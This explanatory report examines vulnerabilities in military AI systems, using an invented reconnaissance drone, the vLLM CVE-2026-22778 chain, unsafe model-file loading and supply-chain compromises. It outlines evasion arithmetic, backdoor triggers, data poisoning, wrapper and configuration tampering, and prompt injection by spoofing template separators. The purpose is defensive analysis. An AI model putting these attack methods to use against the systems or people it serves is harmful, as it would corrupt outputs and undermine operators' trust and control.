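# Software Vulnerabilities and Adversarial Manipulation in Military AI Systems

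## What is a military AI system made of, and where can it be attacked?

A military AI system consists of one or more trained models and the hardware and ordinary software that supply them with data and act on their outputs. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights by running the function over many examples and adjusting them slightly until the outputs are mostly right. Programmers write nearly everything else. Here, "surrounding software" means all the software in the system except the weights: drivers, parsers (programs that take incoming files apart), libraries, servers, interfaces, data links and update tools. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) similarly describes the deployed model as one software component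 connected to sensors, data storage and other parts.

Armed forces use such systems for target recognition, command and control, and staff work. Target-recognition software looks for vehicles, ships or people in images and marks them for an analyst or a weapon. Command-and-control software combines reports from many units and sensors into one picture and helps a commander decide what to do. Language models are used for staff work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT had joined it by 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was added for unclassified work only, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) described as months of security testing. In September, the portal had more than 2 million users in a single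 week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). OpenAI intends ChatGPT mostly for routine tasks there, such as summarizing policy, drafting contract papers and filling in compliance checklists (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The portal can reportedly also analyse drone footage, though this falls well short of selecting targets for a weapon (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*).

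Since September 2025, the US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* mentions this rebranding by the Trump administration.

### A drone, from lens to update

Armed forces publish much less about how target-recognition and command software is built, so this section uses an invented example. A small reconnaissance drone films a road, labels the vehicles on it and sends the labels to an operator. Each image passes through these parts.

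1. **Camera and driver.** The camera turns light into data, and a driver, the program through which a computer operates a device, copies the data into memory. People wrote the driver.
2. **Image decoder.** The decoder unpacks compressed pictures into a grid of pixels, including pictures that other aircraft relay. People wrote this too, though probably not the drone's maker: decoders usually come from a shared library.
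3. **Model.** The model takes the grid and puts out a box around each vehicle with a score for each possible label, perhaps 0.81 for "tank" and 0.12 for "lorry". Training produced the weights. People wrote the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic.
4. **Tracker.** The tracker links boxes from one frame to the next, so that a vehicle keeps its number as it moves. In this drone people wrote it; other designs use a learned one.
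5. **Decision threshold.** The drone reports a label only if its score passes, say, 0.6. A person chose that number, probably after looking at how the model did on test images, so it is a human decision that leans on learned behaviour.
6. **Operator's display.** Written by people.
7. **Data link.** The radio, and the message format that carries labels down and commands up. Written by people.
8. **Update tool.** The program that accepts new software or new weights and installs them. Written by people.

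Training made one item on that list, and even there the weights sit inside a written program.

The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send something into the system, read something from it or change it. For the drone, it includes the radio link and the update tool, as it would for any networked machine. It also includes the road under the camera, because anyone who can park a vehicle there can put data into the model without touching a computer.

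Smith and Ingram divide the attack surface of AI systems in general into learned models, specialized data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Their remarks on run-time environments apply to the drone because engineers train its model on large machines and then have to shrink it for the small computer on board. They commonly do this by quantization, which rounds each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one and usually reduces accuracy slightly. Smith and Ingram report that researchers have also used the artifacts of rounding and compression to trigger misbehaviour planted in a model. The drone's buyer therefore can't rely on tests of the full-size model to show how the compressed version will behave.

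### One wrong label, three causes

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. If the operator's display labels a tank as a "lorry", at least three different vulnerabilities could have caused the error.

The first possibility is a code flaw, a mistake in the program's written instructions. The drone's decoder doesn't check the length of an incoming picture. A hostile radio relays a malformed picture, and the excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, which happens to hold the program's list of label names. From then on, the drone sends "lorry" when the model has correctly identified a tank.

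The fault may instead be a design flaw, a mistake in what the system was designed to trust, permit or record, which is present even if every line of code works as intended. The drone's designers wanted ground observers to be able to correct labels quickly, so the data link accepts a correction from any transmitter that uses the right message format. If an enemy transmitter sends a correction in that format, the software accepts it, as specified.

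The remaining possibility is a learned flaw, a wrong behaviour that comes from training and is stored in the model's weights rather than in a faulty line of code. Few of the drone's training pictures showed tanks under canvas, and many showed lorries under canvas, so the model mistakes a canvas-covered tank for a lorry. A tank crew that discovers this can cause the error by covering their tank with canvas.

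The three flaws need very different repairs. For the decoder, a programmer adds the missing check, and a colleague can confirm by reading the code and testing it that the decoder now rejects malformed pictures. The data link needs messages that carry proof of who sent them, which requires changing the aircraft and every ground station that communicates with it, and then managing the keys. For the canvas problem, somebody has to collect pictures of covered tanks, retrain the model and test it again, including on vehicles it previously got right, because the new weights may get some of those wrong. Such a new error is called a negative flip. A patch is a change that removes a known vulnerability from a system already in use, and how far retraining can serve as one is a large, separate question.

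Diagnosis is difficult because the operator sees the same word each time. Reading the source code can expose the decoder's mistake and, if the reviewer thinks to look for it, the data link's, but it will not show that a tarpaulin fools the model. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that training sets the billions of parameters that determine a neural network's behaviour, so a human auditor cannot judge safety by looking at the model's code. Conversely, retraining the model on covered tanks does not secure the open radio.

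These kinds of weakness overlap somewhat. For example, a bad choice of training pictures could be called a design flaw, since someone chose them. Repair depends on where the wrong behaviour is now located. The kinds can also combine. *Threat Modeling for AI*, a 2025 paper on how defenders should map such systems, points out that conventional vulnerabilities can serve as entry points for attacks on the model, and that a weakness in the model can make a conventional break-in worse.

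### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Security engineers sort attacks by what the owner loses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the usual three categories to machine learning. Attacks on integrity cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality make the system leak information, and attacks on availability stop it working. The false "lorry" is a loss of integrity. If an enemy used the drone's answers to work out which vehicles were in its training set, that would be a loss of confidentiality. Smith and Ingram add some less dramatic aims that would suit a military opponent, such as slowing the system down or making it raise so many false alarms that nobody believes it.

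An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, and using one against a working system is called evasion. In the standard illustration, from 2013, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus with a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the model labelled the bus an ostrich. The tarpaulin is a cruder form of evasion. According to the National Academies, altered inputs often work equally well on several networks that do similar jobs, even when they were trained on different data. An attacker who cannot obtain the drone's model may therefore be able to practise on another.

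Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, for instance by swapping the labels on some pictures. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model or a program, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a well-known 2017 experiment, the trigger was a small yellow square that made the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model classified stop signs without the square correctly. A drone with a poisoned model could pass every acceptance test if no test picture contained the trigger.

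Attackers commonly reach the data or the program through the software supply chain, which consists of the outside libraries, models, data and tools used to build a system, and the people and services that deliver them. The drone's decoder came from such a chain, and its initial weights quite possibly did too. Smith and Ingram recount one case of contamination in early 2024, when investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

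Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, send messages or change files. GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), but the term covers a wide range of products, and it is unclear from the count alone how many of them can act on anything.

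Defenders use red teams, groups of testers who attack a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. In the United States, an accountable official must also grant an authorization to operate, a formal decision that the security risk is acceptable and the system may go into use. Neither step catches every vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a patch exists.

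### The public list of vulnerabilities

People who run widely used software can learn about its flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each flaw an identifier so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Software suppliers, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams can become numbering authorities, which assign the identifiers and publish a short record of each flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should name the versions that contain a fix. The drone's maker would look up its decoder library, find the record, and install the fixed version.

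The rules do not exclude AI. They forbid a numbering authority from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and they mention machine learning by name. Learned flaws fit the rules poorly for other reasons.

One difficulty is how to count vulnerabilities. Two problems get two identifiers if a supplier can fix one independently of the other. This is usually clear with code, but suppose the drone misreads both tanks under canvas and tanks in snow. Retraining changes many weights together, so it's hard to see how anyone could establish in advance whether these are two flaws or one. It is also unclear what counts as a "fixed version" if the new weights only misread covered tanks less often. Another rule holds that getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. This rule was presumably meant for malware scanners and similar tools,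 but a vehicle recognizer is also an imperfect detector, so the rule could exclude attacks that fool it.

People in the field disagree about whether this is a defect in the list. The chip maker NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, defends the list. It argues that a model that gives a wrong output on an adversarial example is performing inference as designed, much as a database works as designed when a careless website passes it an attacker's query. In NVIDIA's view, the flaw is in the application, which should have controlled access or detected the hostile queries. An identifier for the model would only repeat that models as a class are open to such attacks. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because that is a particular file that people can track and avoid.

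The argument is decent for a web service. It is weaker for the drone, because its makers can't control who drives under the camera. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a companion catalogue of weakness types, also draws the line elsewhere. Most weaknesses in its catalogue describe insecure behaviour, and *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* treats behaviour that comes from data as no different in principle from behaviour that comes from code. As of April 2026, one of the four AI-specific entries there is poor handling of adversarial inputs. Yet MITRE largely agrees with NVIDIA on the facts: many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities are common weaknesses of the sort found in most software.

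The counts look partly consistent with that. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a set of cooperating AI programs to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Around 1.05% concerned traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain and 0.52% concerned adversarial attacks, or roughly 1,300 and 700 records. The second figure doesn't measure how rare learned flaws are, because the CVE list was never built to collect them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found 312,868 security-related discussions among developers about AI projects on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier. Many of those discussions are presumably questions, duplicates or false alarms, but even after a heavy discount for these, many security problems remain outside the list.

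The CVE list also has a gap for military systems, because the CVE Program tells numbering authorities not to assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the drone's decoder is an open-source library, its flaws can appear on the list, where both the maker and the enemy can read them. But a tracker written only for this drone would normally have no entry, however many flaws it has.

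## How do flaws in ordinary software become flaws in the AI system?

A model needs other programs to load its weights, prepare its inputs and pass on its outputs. An attacker who controls one of those programs can control what the model computes or what its users see, even if the model is well trained. Xiao and colleagues pointed this out in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), which reported flaws in three frameworks for building and running models (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch) and in the open-source packages they relied on. Attackers could use the flaws to crash a recognition program, make it misread its input or take over the computer it ran on.

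Ordinary software still seems to cause most of the security problems in AI systems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* collected about 2.2 million discussions by following links from models on Hugging Face to the matching projects on GitHub, then used a trained classifier to pick out the 312,868 that concerned security. The researchers drew a random sample of these, removed the classifier's mistakes and sorted the remaining 753 posts by hand. They recorded 1,525 instances of 32 kinds of issue, and 84% of the instances were outside the model and its data: 945 in the system's own software and 339 in outside tools and services. The rest were in models (164) and data (77).

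The definition of a security issue was broad and included 325 compatibility problems, such as a crash on an unsupported file type, which many engineers would call bugs. Even without these, 80% of the instances are in ordinary software. Underreporting is a harder problem, because developers can only report what they notice, and a crash is much easier to notice than a poisoned dataset. The figures show where developers spend their effort, and probably understate the share of learned flaws.

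Flaws in ordinary software reach the AI system mainly through model files, the servers that run the models, the parsers that prepare their inputs, and the outside libraries, wrappers and settings around them.

### Model files

Opening a file of model weights, which are a long list of numbers, is often unsafe because many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the stored object, and those steps can include calls to other functions on the computer. Python carries out the steps as it opens the file, so whoever wrote the file can run code with all the permissions of the program that loads it. That code can copy the system's data, crash the system, or leave the trained weights unaltered and change the model's labels before the system outputs them.

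Pickle works as its designers intended, so this is a design flaw. The format suits a programmer who reopens her own files, but it was a mistake to adopt it for files that strangers exchange. Unsafe file loading came up 85 times in the posts that *Securing the AI Supply Chain* sorted, and developers there recommended two fixes. One is to keep pickle off unless the user deliberately enables it. The other is safetensors, a format that holds blocks of numbers and a description of each, with no place for instructions, so a model file is no longer a program. Software that reads safetensors must still check lengths, like any parser, and the format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

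Smith and Ingram report that malicious models were still turning up on Hugging Face in early 2025, a year after the first large find, and that these models exploited the same weakness. They blame a limited choice of formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. The second explanation is more convincing because the safetensors format was already available.

PyTorch, the successor to Torch, kept pickle but added a restricted loading mode that was supposed to accept only weights. PyTorch's documentation treated this mode as safe. A researcher then showed that a malicious file could still run commands in it, according to *torch.load with weights_only=True leads to remote code execution* in OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions, and version 2.6.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Tenable's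 *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale. The flaw exposed even users who had followed the security advice. A filter on pickle has to catch every dangerous instruction a file might contain, but safetensors needs no such filter because its files contain no instructions to run.

Old formats cause a related problem in Keras, a library for building models. A Keras model can contain a small custom function, which the library stores in a form that can also run code when the model is loaded. Later versions of Keras have a safe mode to prevent this, but Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still uses the old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions. An attacker can therefore supply a file in the old format, even if the library is fully updated.

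Software engineers call this kind of burden technical debt, meaning a compromise that saves work now but creates more later. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015, from experience at Google, that machine-learning systems are especially prone to it because they have the usual maintenance problems of code as well as their own. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of such debt, which they linked to 12 security vulnerabilities and 6 safety hazards. These figures count what researchers have written about, so they don't measure how often technical debt leads to a break-in, but the Keras case clearly illustrates how it could. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, so they presumably face at least as much pressure as Google to keep loading old files.

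### Model servers and their controls

A model server holds a model in memory and answers requests from other programs over a network. It commonly also has a management interface through which an operator can load, replace or remove models. Programmers tend to write these servers for laboratory networks that only colleagues use, so they leave the login off by default. If someone later connects the server to a larger network without turning the login on, anyone who can reach the management interface can replace or remove the model.

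*Securing the AI Supply Chain* cites a discussion in which a developer reported that more than 1,000 installations of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, were open to the public internet. Their users had copied a setting that made the program accept connections from anywhere, apparently without knowing what it did. About 22% of the posts in the study included deployment problems, most commonly insecure defaults and careless settings.

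What an attacker can do depends on which part of the server is exposed. An attacker may be able to crash the server just by sending it requests. Developers described servers whose memory use climbed during normal work until they crashed, and an attacker could presumably speed this up. If the server fails to keep its users separate, an attacker could also read other users' data. Some users of Meta's Llama 3.3 reported receiving fragments of text and code that seemed to come from other people's sessions, though they weren't certain.

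The management interface is the most dangerous part for an intruder to control. Suppose that analysts at headquarters run the drone's footage through a second, larger model on such a server. An intruder with access to the interface could replace that model with one that never labels anything a tank. The server would still answer promptly and without reporting errors, so monitoring its speed and error rate would not reveal the change.

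The repairs are familiar from other network software. The server should require a login on every route, grant permission to query models separately from permission to change them, accept only local connections until an administrator allows others, and run under an account with few permissions. Developers in the study had proposed nearly all of these repairs for one project or another. They take less work than retraining a model, but they work only if the server applies them everywhere, as a serious vulnerability in vLLM showed in 2026.

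### The vLLM vulnerability of February 2026

vLLM is a widely used open-source server for language models, including models that accept pictures and video. The vulnerability has the identifier CVE-2026-22778 and became public on 2 February 2026. It allowed an outsider to take over the server by sending it a link to a video. GitLab's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10 ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, the ability to run one's own commands on somebody else's machine).

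The attack combined two mistakes, one of which was in how vLLM handled errors. When a client sent an invalid image, the image-reading library produced an error message containing an address in the server's memory, and vLLM passed the message on to the client. Such an address helps an attacker because operating systems place a program's data at random positions each time it starts, so that someone who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8.

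The other mistake was in a decoder for JPEG2000, a picture format that can also appear inside video. The decoder is part of OpenCV and FFmpeg, media libraries that many programs share. Malformed data made it write past the end of the memory set aside for the picture, the same class of flaw as the one in the drone's decoder. vLLM fetched and decoded the video automatically, so nobody at the receiving end had to click on anything.

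By default, a vLLM server required no login. Setting an access key did not make the server safe, because one route into it ran the vulnerable code before checking the key. The flaw affected only servers with a video model, starting with version 0.8.3. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software, including vLLM. Its page *CVE-2026-22778* notes that the vLLM vulnerability depends on the flaw in the decoder, which has its own identifier from 2025. So vLLM's programmers inherited the more dangerous of the two flaws, and Red Hat inherited both. MITRE's entry lists eight Red Hat updates for four product versions. In July 2026 it still listed the status of another product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, as unknown. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so its customers had to install the update or stop serving video models.

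Repairing the decoder alone would have broken this attack chain but left the leaked address available to anyone who found another memory flaw, so a sensible repair covers both. On 3 February, one day after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and would gain total control. That was early to look for victims, so the entry gives little idea of what happened later.

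### Parsers of pictures, video and messages

Parsers in reconnaissance and intelligence systems have to process material that an opponent has made or arranged. A reconnaissance system films the enemy, and an intelligence system may read the enemy's captured files and intercepted messages. A login keeps unauthorized users off a server, but it can't keep hostile data out of these parsers.

The typical parser flaw is a missing length check, like the one in the drone's decoder. Programmers have written many decoders in languages such as C and C++ for speed, but these languages don't check lengths automatically. In the best case, the program only crashes. An attacker who knows the memory layout may be able to read the memory, change the model's output or run commands.

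Adding the check fixes only one flaw. Programmers can guard against the whole class by writing parsers in a language that checks every memory access, or by running the parser in a separate process with almost no permissions, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. It also helps to remove decoders the system doesn't need, such as those for the library's twenty other picture formats if the drone's camera and its partner aircraft produce only one.

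Some mistakes in preparing inputs change the model's answer without corrupting any memory. Models usually take pictures of a fixed size, so a program shrinks each picture first. Many shrinking methods use only some of the original pixels. An attacker who knows which ones can prepare a large picture that looks harmless to a person but turns into a different picture when shrunk. The model may then label the small picture correctly. Developers discussed this attack in connection with TensorFlow, and *Securing the AI Supply Chain* notes that they proposed stricter input validation, with no change to the model. A shrinking method that averages all the pixels would also make the attack much harder. The effect resembles evasion, but the fault is in the code that prepares the input, and a programmer can repair it quickly without changing the weights.

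Language models have an equivalent flaw. The surrounding software joins the operator's instructions and the user's text into a single stream, with separators between them. Some templates used ordinary words as separators, which any user could type. A user could type a separator to end their part of the stream early, then write text that the model would treat as an instruction from the operator. Developers can fix this by using reserved separators and stripping them from anything a user sends. This blocks one method of prompt injection, but the model may still follow an instruction that appears where ordinary text belongs.

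### Libraries, wrappers and settings

Most of the code in an AI system comes from outside the organization that builds it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure how much. They listed the tasks that software must do between collecting data and answering a request, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only the 48 projects for which a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented use in production.

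These projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and name 4,664 packages that they need. Those packages need others, which brings the total to 11,508. Together, the packages add 309 million lines that the projects' builders did not choose, nearly four times as many as the projects themselves contain.

No single system is likely to use all 48 projects, and the drone would carry only a fraction of them. Much of the code in a package also never runs in a given program. But the count leaves out graphics drivers and the further dependencies of projects in C and C++, where memory flaws are most common. The drone also depends on software it doesn't carry, since the tools used to train its model could have altered the weights.

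Attackers can enter this chain in several ways. In the PyTorch compromise of late 2022, they exploited a package name. PyTorch's nightly builds, experimental versions released daily, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. The attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software. As configured for the nightly builds, Python's installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's index, so developers who requested the real package got the malicious one. According to Smith and Ingram, it collected and sent out user names, network addresses, system settings, account files and the contents of users' home directories.

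The attackers did not have to break into PyTorch, because the installer's rules treated a package's name as proof of its identity. The installer followed those rules correctly, so the flaw was in the design, in how the parts fitted together. The attackers gained information, but the same access would have let them tamper with any model a victim was training. Developers can prevent this kind of attack by tying each package to one source and having the installer compare the file with a known checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does.

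Attackers have also exploited a flaw in how Ultralytics, a project that makes object-detection software of roughly the sort the drone would need, published its packages. They released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. According to *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, developers of other projects found the miners running in their own applications. Mining is easy to spot because it uses a lot of computing power, but a version that failed to detect certain vehicles would have been much harder to notice.

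Wrappers and configuration files receive less scrutiny than packages, partly because they look routine. A wrapper is a script between the user and the model that builds the prompt, passes it on and formats the answer. A configuration file supplies its settings, such as the drone's decision threshold. If someone changes that threshold from 0.6 to 0.99, the drone will report almost nothing, but its weights will still pass every integrity check.

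In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested how well defenders would notice such tampering. They left fifteen language and vision-language models untouched and altered only the wrapper and the configuration file. The wrapper changed the model's answer after the model produced it, but only when a hidden marker in the wrapper matched coded values in the configuration file. Someone who read only one of the files would find little that looked suspicious. The changes to the answers were harmless, such as an added banner, a disclaimer or extra emphasis.

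On the five models in the main test, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases. Arif and colleagues then tried four defences separately: inspecting the configuration file, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious text, and signing the model but not the wrapper or configuration file. The altered output still got through in 68% to 82% of cases. This drop is weak evidence that the defences helped, because it also occurred with the signature, which didn't cover the altered files. They attribute the cases where the output didn't get through to the way programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

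Accuracy tests would not have caught the tampering either, because they extract the answer and don't check the text around it. On a standard test of judging whether a film review is positive, the score fell from 91.3% to 90.8%.

The wrapper acts after the model has finished and would work in much the same way on any model, so the number of models makes the result look broader than it is. The attack also needs a secret key on the victim's running system, and an attacker who can put one there already has some access. The more useful finding is that the attack stops when the signature covers the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the configuration file, because an altered file then fails the check. In the drone's case, the threshold and the list of label names would need the same protection as the weights.

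A signature proves who packaged a bundle, but not that the packaging process was secure. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automatic build system of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many different language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys for cloud services. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the release could carry a valid signature because the malicious code went through the legitimate build system. An outsider can also check an ordinary program by building it again from its source code and comparing the two files. This check doesn't work for trained models, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give slightly different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering.

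### Do military systems use the same components?

All of these studies examined civilian code. Whether their findings hold for military systems depends largely on whether those systems contain the same programs, and public evidence on that is patchy.

The most direct evidence concerns model servers. The US Department of Defense runs Iron Bank, a public store of hardened containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and hardening reduces its known weaknesses. Iron Bank's *NVidia Triton Inference Server* is a request to add NVIDIA's open-source model server, which runs models from TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks and is unrelated to torchtriton. The department built its own version. In a later Iron Bank bug report, a user compared that build with NVIDIA's original and found that some libraries seemed to be missing, so at least one person was trying to use it.

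NVIDIA also labels some of its products as suitable for government customers. Its *Currently Designated “Government Ready” Software* includes PyTorch, the Triton server and DeepStream, a toolkit for analysing video. The list shows what NVIDIA offers, but not who has bought it.

This evidence shows that the US defence department prepares a common civilian model server, with the usual frameworks behind it, for its own programmes. It doesn't identify a weapon that runs Triton or PyTorch, or connect the vLLM vulnerability to any military network. Some military systems are also designed to accept outside code. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, for example, hosts third-party applications.

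Some of the civilian findings should apply to military systems better than others. If a military programme uses the same version of a decoder as civilian systems, it has the same missing length check, and data from a sensor can reach that decoder even on a network with no connection to the internet. The findings on exposed servers should apply less well, because the 1,000 open installations of ComfyUI were on the public internet, and an attacker would usually need access to a closed military network before they could exploit a missing login there. The danger from model files depends on where a programme gets its models and who checks them, which is seldom public.

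Hardening should remove some of these flaws before a program reaches a military user, but only those that someone has already found. A container from Iron Bank must still go through the receiving programme's own authorization-to-operate process. Iron Bank keeps no restricted versions of its containers, so a foreign intelligence service can download the same hardened server and look for flaws the department missed.

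## When is it easier to deceive the model than to break into its software?

Deceiving the model is easier when an attacker, such as a tank crew with a tarpaulin, can put something in front of a sensor but cannot access the software behind it. An attacker who already controls the software seldom needs to deceive the model, because changing its output directly is simpler and more reliable. Most real cases fall between these two, and the choice then depends mainly on how much the attacker knows about the model and how well the deception works outdoors.

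### How an attacker computes a deception

Researchers usually treat evasion as an optimization problem. Let x be an image, stored as a list of numbers, y its correct label, and f the model. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change to the image, d, that raises the loss as far as possible:

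maximize L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. In a common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which keeps the change too faint for people to notice.

The attacker needs to know which way to push each number in the image, and can find out from the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number increases. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Smith and Ingram use as their example, calculates the gradient once, then raises each number by the full ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by the full ε where the gradient is negative. For a small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

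Because of that sum, faint changes can have a large effect. Suppose the drone's picture of a tank is 32 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, and the model scores "tank" at 0.81. Let ε be 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and let the gradient's average absolute value be 0.05. The loss then rises by about 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's score, so the score for "tank" drops to about 0.17, far below the drone's threshold of 0.6. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to a real model as long as the changes stay small.

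An attacker without a copy of the model can't calculate its gradient, but can send it many slightly different inputs and use the answers to find where its decision changes. The attacker can also train a similar model, compute an input that deceives it, and hope that the same input deceives the target.

The limit ε is more useful in research than in combat. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) credits Brown and colleagues with pointing out in 2018 that real attackers may have more freedom than such limits allow. For a tank crew, it doesn't matter whether a person would notice the canvas in a photograph if nobody looks at the photograph.

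### Why deception is harder outdoors

An attacker can set every pixel value in a stored image exactly, but outdoors they can only change objects in the scene. The light, viewing angle, distance and camera then affect the values that reach the model. The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches and turns, so attackers look for one that raises the model's loss on average over many simulated views. Such a pattern usually works less well in any single view than one made for that view alone. Printers also can't reproduce every colour, and fine detail disappears with distance because the camera blends neighbouring spots into one pixel. Dakota Digital Academy shows a sweater whose swirling pattern makes its wearer invisible to object-recognition software, but says that it generally fails outside controlled settings.

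*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for RAND, a US research organization, tested how far these difficulties protect military systems. In its scenario, an enemy tries to hide a valuable vehicle from American sensors. A drone flying at up to 400 feet filmed a Jeep Wrangler, which stood in for the vehicle, as it drove through foliage and open desert, with and without printed patches on the Jeep or beside its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, then searched the footage for the Jeep. The researchers had full knowledge of each detector, which is the best case for an attacker.

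Patches that Zhang and colleagues added digitally to stored pictures cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet up, they could still confuse a detector, for example by making it identify one Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves.

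The conclusion is reasonable for aircraft at 25,000 feet, but the experiment is less reassuring about small drones. A drone that descends to check a suspicious vehicle, or dives at one, passes through the range at which the patches had some effect. The study doesn't give success rates by altitude, and the 100-foot limit presumably depends on the camera's resolution and the size of the patch. One detector often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

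Zhang and colleagues add that in video at 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds, and a tracker could follow the vehicle from these glimpses. As they acknowledge, the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Consecutive frames show almost the same view, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle might stay hidden for much longer than three seconds.

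### Radar, sound and several sensors at once

Paint does not affect radar. To deceive a radar that builds up pictures of the ground, an enemy has to send energy back to it, and the cheapest way is with corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots. Zhang and colleagues simulated one-foot reflectors on top of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both finding and naming the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56. Reflectors also hide a vehicle poorly, because an analyst who sees a bright spot can tell that something man-made is there.

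For intercepted speech, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated one. A program that identified Mandarin speakers by voice was right 82% of the time. An attack computed from a speech model's gradients lowered this to 70%, added static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. A more basic weakness is that, in a test over a real radio link, noise made both the altered and the unaltered recordings unusable for automatic transcription. Other researchers had by then reported attacks on speaker recognition that worked through the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials, and Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks might be nearing practical use.

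To deceive a system that combines several sensors, an attacker must fool more than one of them. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tells its testers to consider effects on multiple sensors.

Extra sensors help only if the software combines their data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and laser ranging, but its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of her movement. No attacker was involved, but a military tracker with the same design flaw would be much easier to deceive, because an attacker would only need to make its classification of an object keep changing.

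### What the attacker has to know and reach

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and a simple network that classified 73% of them correctly. An attacker with the network's weights reduced its accuracy to 8%. Without the weights, an attacker reduced it to 10% with both the training data and the network's design, 15% with only the design, 16% with only the training data, and 18% with neither.

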